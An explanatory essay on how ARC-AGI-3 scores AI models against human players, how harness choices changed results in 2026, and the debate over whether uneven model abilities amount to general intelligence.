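The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored squares and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until they act, so fast reflexes don't help. They have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player wins by covering all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

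*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains how the designers tried to stop prior knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also ran programs that press buttons at random, and aimed for such a program to beat each level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except the first level of each game, which is easy on purpose.

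The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and kept 110 hidden. It tests leading models on 55 of the hidden games, which it calls "semi-private", and reserves the other 55 for its own competition.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in person at a center in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and about ten people tried each game that the foundation kept. Each person had one attempt at a game, though they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

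The study was careful in some ways. Every game was new to the people who played it, and nobody told them about the connection to AI. But the players were people who could come to a test center in San Francisco on a weekday, not a random sample of any country's adults. The $5 bonus also gave them little reason to persist with a hard game. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people may have failed because they gave up early.

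The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished all of its levels, and it revised or dropped the others. This rule guaranteed that "humans can solve 100% of the games", which means that at least two people finished each game. Humanity's Last Exam did the opposite by keeping only questions that AI models got wrong.

The two-person rule is quite lenient. Suppose only one person in five can finish a game. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two finish is 1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9, or about 62%, so most games of that difficulty would pass.

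The results for the 25 public games, from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, show how far the average player was from 100%. These are five of the games and the total:

| Game | Attempts | Completions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| **All 25 games** | **342** | **145** | **42%** |

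The game lp85 had far more players than any other, but leaving it out only raises the total to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

Players who don't finish a game still get credit for the levels they complete. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the logs are public, so others can check the estimate. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user got a range of 40% to 80% from values read off the paper's graphs. The user called the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its method to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% is fair, but even at 48%, the average tester would have been far ahead of the models of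 March 2026.

### How the scoring works

The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. The ratio is squared, so if the AI takes 20 actions, twice as many as people, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

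The 1% example can't happen in an official test of a leading model. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for finishing a level is (1 ÷ 5)² = 4%.

An AI that needs fewer actions than people can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. The paper gives two different caps. Its text puts the maximum at 115%, but its equation is min(1.15, h ÷ a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the AI's number of actions. The equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so the maximum would be 1.15² ≈ 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also gives a maximum of 1.15 (115%) per level, so the equation seems to be wrong.

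The difference can matter because the foundation averages the levels of a game, weighting each by its number (1 for level 1, 2 for level 2, and so on). Suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game and needs twice as many actions as people on the last. (The public games have six to ten levels, but five makes the example simpler.) With a cap of 115%, its score for the game is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 85%. With a cap of 132%, it would be 96.5%.

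A game score can't exceed 100%, and an AI that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10 ÷ 15 = 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

An AI can get a total of 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for a weaker result on another. In the five-level game, an AI that gets the maximum score on the first four levels could use 19% more actions than people on the last one and still get 100%. So ARC Prize isn't quite right when it writes that 100% means the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

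### Which human sets the baseline

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation replaced this with the median player on each level because it had noticed that luck could affect the best results. On at least one level, a player who made the wrong choice early could no longer finish in the lowest number of actions.

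The new baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, leaving out those who tried but didn't finish. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions. The old baseline, the second-best result, is 30. With an even number of finishers, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle results as the median, so the new baseline is 50. An AI that takes 50 actions would have scored (30 ÷ 50)² = 36% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. The change raised scores at the time by only about half a percentage point.

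In this example, an AI that takes 50 actions does as well as the third-best of the ten people. So matching the "median human" on a hard level can be much harder than matching the average person who tried it. On easy levels that nearly everyone finishes, the two standards are almost the same.

### The software around the model

A **harness** is the software that gives a model its task and tools and saves its notes. It matters a lot in a game with hundreds of moves, because the model can use what it learned earlier only if the harness saves it.

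OpenAI found in July 2026 that the foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see past moves and its own brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of dropping them, as it does in ChatGPT. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

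ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without settings specific to each provider, to keep comparisons between models fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September it has reported results from two harnesses:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
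- The **Provider Adapter** uses the memory features that the model's developer built. These can preserve hidden reasoning between moves and summarize long conversations.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. It is also closer to the product chatbot users have. The conditions still aren't identical, since the people had no notepad.

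A model's score also depends on its setup, including how it sees the game. People saw a picture, while the foundation's harness gave models the grid as text. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with different setups. Giving it images instead of text raised its score on the public games from 13% to 47%. Longer limits on time and actions raised it to 52%, a continuous conversation to 66%, and a pair of note files to 70%. Letting the model look back at any earlier image raised it to 94%, and a tool for reading exact pixel colors raised it to 99%.

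These results apply only to the public games, which anyone building a harness can study. The foundation reports in its paper that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. A good score may therefore partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness. This objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, because its memory features were not built for these games and the foundation tests it on hidden ones.

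### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The models often identified what a key did but not how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. It applied the same theory to the second level, where the theory failed, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, an old arcade game.

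Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the October and November figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its scores for the other recent models in the table match those from the Provider Adapter, so the 97.7% probably comes from that harness too. The page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

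The ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter. Comparing scores across harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

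ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed comparison with people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures are for its highest reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a lower setting. ARC Prize runs each test only once, but luck probably doesn't explain the high scores, because Astra scored at least 96.7% on all six settings.

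Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, not counting bonuses.

Using fewer actions also doesn't prove that Astra learns faster. The score doesn't count time spent thinking, so a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. People had a time limit and earned their bonus for finishing, however many actions they took, so trying a key to see what happened was often a sensible use of their time.

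*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this difference. The researchers asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful attempts by 64 players with public records of language models that used specially built harnesses. Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% were exploration without a specific theory to test, compared with 11% for the models. After a rule first affected the game, people took an average of 91 actions to recognize it, while the models took 24.

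After recognizing all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95 actions to finish it, compared with 49 for the models. Part of the models' advantage therefore came from carrying out a plan rather than learning the rules. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because a language model did much of the labeling and people may play differently when they have to talk. Still, the results suggest that the models' lead doesn't come only from how the benchmark counts actions.

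### What this says about the average person

The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, is better than the average tester at one kind of task, working out small, unfamiliar puzzle games. It finished nearly all of them, while people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. Astra also usually needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

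The people's 42% and Astra's 99.9% come from different games, and the foundation hasn't published a table of human results for the semi-private ones. Its paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, but its testing policy describes the public ones as harder. The difference in games is unlikely to reverse the result for the Provider Adapter, because the average tester would have to finish almost every hidden game to match Astra. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is also above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people, but that lead is less secure.

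The San Francisco testers weren't a random sample, so extending the claim to the average adult requires another assumption. A national sample would have to do far better than they did to beat Astra, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

It is harder to tell how much practice Astra had. The public games were available for months before its release, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right color for each number in a puzzle without being told which color stood for which number. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did, Astra would still be better at them than the average tester, but the result would be weaker evidence that it learns new things quickly.

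ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills. They have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of actions, while most real situations are more complex and open-ended. A system can also do well after its makers prepare it for such games. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with an entry written for the contest, which scored 72.56%.

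The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. A critic might accuse it of moving the goalposts, although it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. At the time, it also presented the gap between people and AI on these games as evidence that AGI had not arrived. The gap has since closed, so that evidence is gone, but people may still be ahead on abilities that the games don't test.

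## Judging whether uneven abilities add up to general intelligence

In 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, while the best model on a set of professional tax assignments failed about nine attempts in ten. Hardly any person has abilities this uneven, so our experience of judging people is a poor guide to whether a model has general intelligence. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in February that the models of the time already had it. The article started a dispute that is partly about what the models can do and partly about what "general intelligence" means.

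### Mathematics

On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a claim about waves that the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Ripples that run inward from all sides of a pond can pile up into a sharp peak. Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing never lasts, so a wave is much less focused at a typical moment than at its worst. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension, with the help of a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The next day OpenAI also had the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a shape can take up if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture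 only in 2025.

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 other open problems, 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed these results in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and it supplied a complete Lean proof for 42%. By October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

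A success rate of 9% is good for problems that specialists had left unsolved, even though it is lower than the exam scores that companies usually advertise. The average adult would solve none of these problems, so we don't need to test 400 adults to know that the chatbot is ahead on them.

A claim about chatbots also requires checking whether users can get the model. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, came from an internal version of Astra, and finding all ten solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. OpenAI released Astra a few weeks later, but the company's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from a stronger internal model. The Next Web reports that the proof took 88 hours and about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that work through a task with little supervision),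 which is more than anyone gets by typing a question into ChatGPT.

### Calculations and whole projects in physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess. Many specialists changed a calculation from one of their own papers. For example, one original calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem was to find the corresponding result in four dimensions. The solver has to work out what the terse question means, find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. Someone who had co-written the original paper needed about a day.

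GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but each time the specialists found an error in their own solution. Astra still got 46 right without web search, so it must have memorized a large part of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues ran the test only once, and some specialists had used AI to work out their answers, so those answers might have leaked. Neither problem is likely to explain a score this high.

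Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them. Physicists also have to find a question worth asking, turn it into a calculation, and switch to a related question if the calculation proves too hard. In the researchers' experience, current agents do this badly and pursue details that a person would find uninteresting. The researchers admit they can't quantify this.

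*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests more of the job. Forty-two physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. The agent gets a brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project, then has ten hours to read the literature, choose its methods, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it must get the right numbers and meet every requirement the physicist considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Astra passed 23%.

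The physicists read Astra's failed attempts and seldom found that it lacked knowledge or had miscalculated. In 48% of the failures its reasoning wasn't rigorous enough. It would, for instance, check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In 34% it lacked a physicist's sense of what matters, such as which source of error dominates an experiment. (An attempt could fail for several reasons.)

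The review also found nine attempts that had failed only because of grading faults. Counting those as passes raised Astra's score in that round from 15% to 20%, a large correction for a test that experts had already checked twice. You and colleagues then fixed the faulty tasks and ran or graded them again.

No people took this test under the same conditions. The physicists reported spending about 270 days on each original project, so few of them would have finished in ten hours. An average adult would almost certainly not pass any part of the test.

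### Long professional work

The 50 tax assignments come from Surge AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers. They include 1,789 files in total and cover individual returns, partnerships, estates and international taxation. The agent has to read the client's records and notice problems that the client may have missed. In Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts.

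An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading criteria. Suppose an assignment has 40 equally weighted criteria, so an attempt must meet 38 to pass. An agent that meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes just 22% of its attempts. At 85%, it passes about 5%. An agent could therefore score 10.8% even if its work is mostly right. Mostly right may still not be good enough for the client, since one wrong figure can spoil a tax return.

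The company Vals AI tests a narrower part of the same field, the kind of research questions a company's tax department handles. The best model scored 77.64% on its test in September. The two tests use different scoring, so the gap between 78% and 11% doesn't measure how much harder whole assignments are, but it fits the pattern in physics.

Surge AI gives no score for people. An ordinary adult would probably score close to zero, because most adults couldn't prepare a partnership's tax return at all, but nobody has measured this. An experienced tax accountant's score would be more useful.

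Low scores on such tests can also go out of date within months. On Surge AI's healthcare assignments, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, scores 4.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scores 48.3%.

The unevenness is easiest to see in a single model. These are GPT-6 Astra's results in the tests by Chandra and colleagues, You and colleagues and Surge AI:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
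|---|---|
| Unpublished physics calculations | 98% |
| Reading professional charts | 71% |
| Finance assignments | 37% |
| Healthcare assignments | 28% |
| Whole physics projects | 23% |
| Professional spreadsheets | 23% |
| Tax assignments | 5% |

Each test has its own pass mark, so the numbers aren't on one scale. They also show that Astra falls short of professional standards, but most adults would fall much further short.

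### Where ordinary adults are still ahead

Finding out where the average person is better than a chatbot requires tests of things the average person can do. Published tests of this kind soon go out of date. Reading analog clocks was a good example in 2025, but the scores are for older models. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 were another good example until September. The best models also get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right on single attempts. Surge AI's chart test doesn't help either, because it includes survival curves from medical trials and engineers' frequency plots, which most adults have never learned to read.

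Some differences remain, though the evidence for them is thinner than one might expect.

**Physical tasks.** A chatbot can explain how to change a diaper but can't change one. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) name manual dexterity and everyday visual scenes as hard for AI systems but effortless for people. They are making a general point and give no test scores. The gap in dexterity is obvious, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the gap in everyday vision has become small, at least for still pictures.

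A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the third month, but a chatbot's model normally stays the same after training. The chatbot can still learn within a conversation and read notes that its software has saved, which is how Astra learned unfamiliar games. It is unclear whether notes can replace months of experience in a job, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is too old to settle the question.

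The best models did worse on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions when they had to be right every time, and models were also unreliable on the harder physics projects. Opus 5.5 passed 45% of the physics tasks at least once in three tries, but only 27% of its attempts succeeded. A proper comparison would need ordinary adults to answer the same easy questions several times.

The average adult is clearly better than the best models at physical tasks and probably better at learning a job over months. The models are better at most tasks that can be posed as a written question, often by a very wide margin.

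### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence, including people who are far from brilliant.
2. We know this from what they say and do. Nobody looks inside their heads to check.
3. What counts is breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning that the ability in each field is more than superficial.
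4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current language models have the breadth and the depth.
6. Nothing else is necessary. A system doesn't have to be perfect or master everything, and it needs neither a body nor human-like workings.

They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how the researchers sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, for which they cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. The middle level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The researchers judged that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because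 hardly any people reach it.

It's fair to say that a definition of general intelligence that excludes nearly everyone isn't a definition of human intelligence. The same reasoning answers some popular objections to calling chatbots generally intelligent. A chatbot that invents a court case has made a serious mistake, but people also misremember things with confidence, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

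### Factual claims that later results have overtaken

In their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good test results with intelligence. Part of their argument relies on claims about what models can do, and some of those claims have held up better than others.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the proofs that language models had found for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They write that the proofs came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems were still open only because few people had worked on them. That was a reasonable view of the earlier results, but it doesn't fit the unit distance problem, another Erdős problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for 80 years.

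The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a type of square grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found one that does. The gain is about 1% for every doubling of the number of points, which compounds to 22% after 20 doublings (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the result the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had written it without AI help.

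The Decoder points out that the model solved this geometry problem with tools from algebraic number theory. Carrying a method from one field into another is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean by transfer, which they say current systems lack. It could also be called recombination, but so could much of human mathematics. The local smoothing proof is even harder to dismiss as recombination because it uses a new auxiliary equation.

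They also write that models depend heavily on people to set up tasks and to check and correct the work. OpenAI says the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model with no special software for searching through proofs. In mathematics, then, people still choose the problems, but much of their other help has become unnecessary.

Their claim that models struggle with long tasks has held up better. The physics projects and tax assignments support it, although the jump in the healthcare scores suggests that it may not hold for long. But models struggle with these tasks compared with physicists and accountants, and Chen and colleagues never claimed that general intelligence requires matching a professional at every job.

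The economic evidence in the reply was weak from the start. Two of the studies, on how much of people's work AI can do, appeared in 2023, before any current model existed. Another estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But a company can fail to profit from a very able employee, so a small productivity gain is weak evidence about AI's ability.

### Mitchell's account of jagged intelligence

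In her June 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as having "jagged intelligence". Models excel at some problems and fail unexpectedly on others that look similar. One skill is usually a good sign of related skills in people, but often isn't in models.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many does Oliver have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse. A child may also be misled by such a detail, but we would be surprised if someone who can prove theorems was.

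Mitchell attributes models' uneven abilities to how they learn. A language model learns by predicting text, whereas people explore the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them. This explanation is plausible, but Mitchell doesn't test it against others in the essay, and developers now also train models extensively on tasks with checkable answers.

The examples are also getting old. Besides the kiwis, they include GPT-4, which did far better on programming questions from before its training ended than on later ones. The general description still fits the profile of late 2026, but several of the gaps look less strange when compared with people's, since plenty of students do well in physics exams and then find research hard.

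Uneven abilities most weaken the second and fourth steps of Chen and colleagues' argument. They are right that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models. But a little evidence is enough for a person because people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. We learn much less about a chatbot from the same conversation or exam score, so judging both by the same amount of evidence doesn't treat them equally.

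This makes a few good results weaker evidence of general ability. It matters less as testers check more abilities directly, because they have less left to infer. Chen and colleagues' case was therefore stronger in December than in February, although the work on long tasks shows that testers had barely begun to check many abilities.

Mitchell would want better tests before accepting this. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could borrow some from research on babies and animals. The interview mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to small movements that questioners made when it reached the right number. It failed when they didn't know the answer. Open problems in mathematics are a good control against this kind of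 error. For example, questioners couldn't have hinted at how to prove local smoothing in every dimension, because nobody knew.

### Whether the workings matter

Other objections would apply however well the models performed. One is that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could then sort new ones. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons think about people as we do.

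In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, like Block, that a machine with stored replies wouldn't be intelligent. He adds that when we infer intelligence from behavior, we should take into account everything we know about the source. For example, a glance is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit.

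This is a good reason to be more careful with a chatbot than with a person. But we can examine the suspicious fruit more closely, for example by cutting it open or planting the seeds, and at some point it would be odd to keep doubting. Maudlin disagrees and says no performance would be enough by itself. If so, test results can't settle the dispute, because it is about the meaning of the word.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes, because we built the models and know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behavior, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent.

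Saying that a model predicts the next word doesn't seem enough to show that it isn't intelligent. This describes what the training rewarded, but it doesn't explain how a model came to use number theory on a geometry problem. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the *Nature* article, says that we still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete explanation wouldn't settle whether they are intelligent, just as people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained everything they do in terms of nerve cells.

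Differences in how people and chatbots work matter most when they lead to differences in behavior. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. Anyone who relies on a chatbot needs to know about this difference. A test can also measure it, so it belongs with the evidence on breadth and depth.

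### Goals, a body and quick learning

Chen and colleagues give the shortest defense for their last step, that general intelligence requires nothing else. They grant that models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions. To argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, they mention Stephen Hawking and imagine an alien who talks to us by radio.

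In another comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life, and that the case for a body rests on this requirement rather than on having limbs. Conner's objection was stronger in February than it is now, because Astra also adapted to feedback in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where it had to act to find out the rules. Conner also thinks general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. The games didn't test this, since winning was always the goal.

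Daniel Story finds a contradiction in Chen and colleagues' argument. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics bring up tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call that demand biased toward humans, but their own definition has the same bias because it uses human abilities as the standard. The word "almost" lets a system fail some tasks, but they don't say how many.

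Chen and colleagues' treatment of learning has a similar gap. They answer the objection that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good as one who needed one year. That is true of chess skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, so a critic who accepts that definition has no reason to accept the answer.

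If broad and deep performance is enough for general intelligence, the models of late 2026 very probably have it. Someone who also requires a model to retain what it learns, or to have its own goals, can reasonably say that these models don't have general intelligence, or that we can't yet tell.

### Having general intelligence and having more of it

None of this shows that a chatbot has more general intelligence than the average person. Chen and colleagues write that general intelligence comes in degrees, and that children, average adults and Einstein all have it. A seven-year-old has general intelligence but is less capable than most adults, and their conclusion would be true of a model at that level. A headline that turns it into "AI is smarter than you" therefore overstates it.

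*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" comes with expectations about superhuman machines and the end of office work, which the article's argument doesn't address.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of ranking things by intelligence involves arbitrary choices. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve goals in many environments, but they see no neutral way to list all the possible goals and weigh them against each other. For any formula that scores a model, someone can write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

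They argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. One excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that a model has broad ability either.

If one system is better than another at everything, it is more intelligent no matter how we weight the different abilities. GPT-6 Astra is probably better than GPT-4 at everything, or very nearly everything.

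A chatbot and the average adult are harder to compare, because each can do things that the other can't. Astra can adapt a calculation from a paper on five-dimensional black holes, and the average adult can look after a toddler for an afternoon. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition suggests that looking after a toddler should count as intelligence. If it does, the ranking depends on how much weight it gets. If only problems that fit on a page count, there is much less in the adult's favor.
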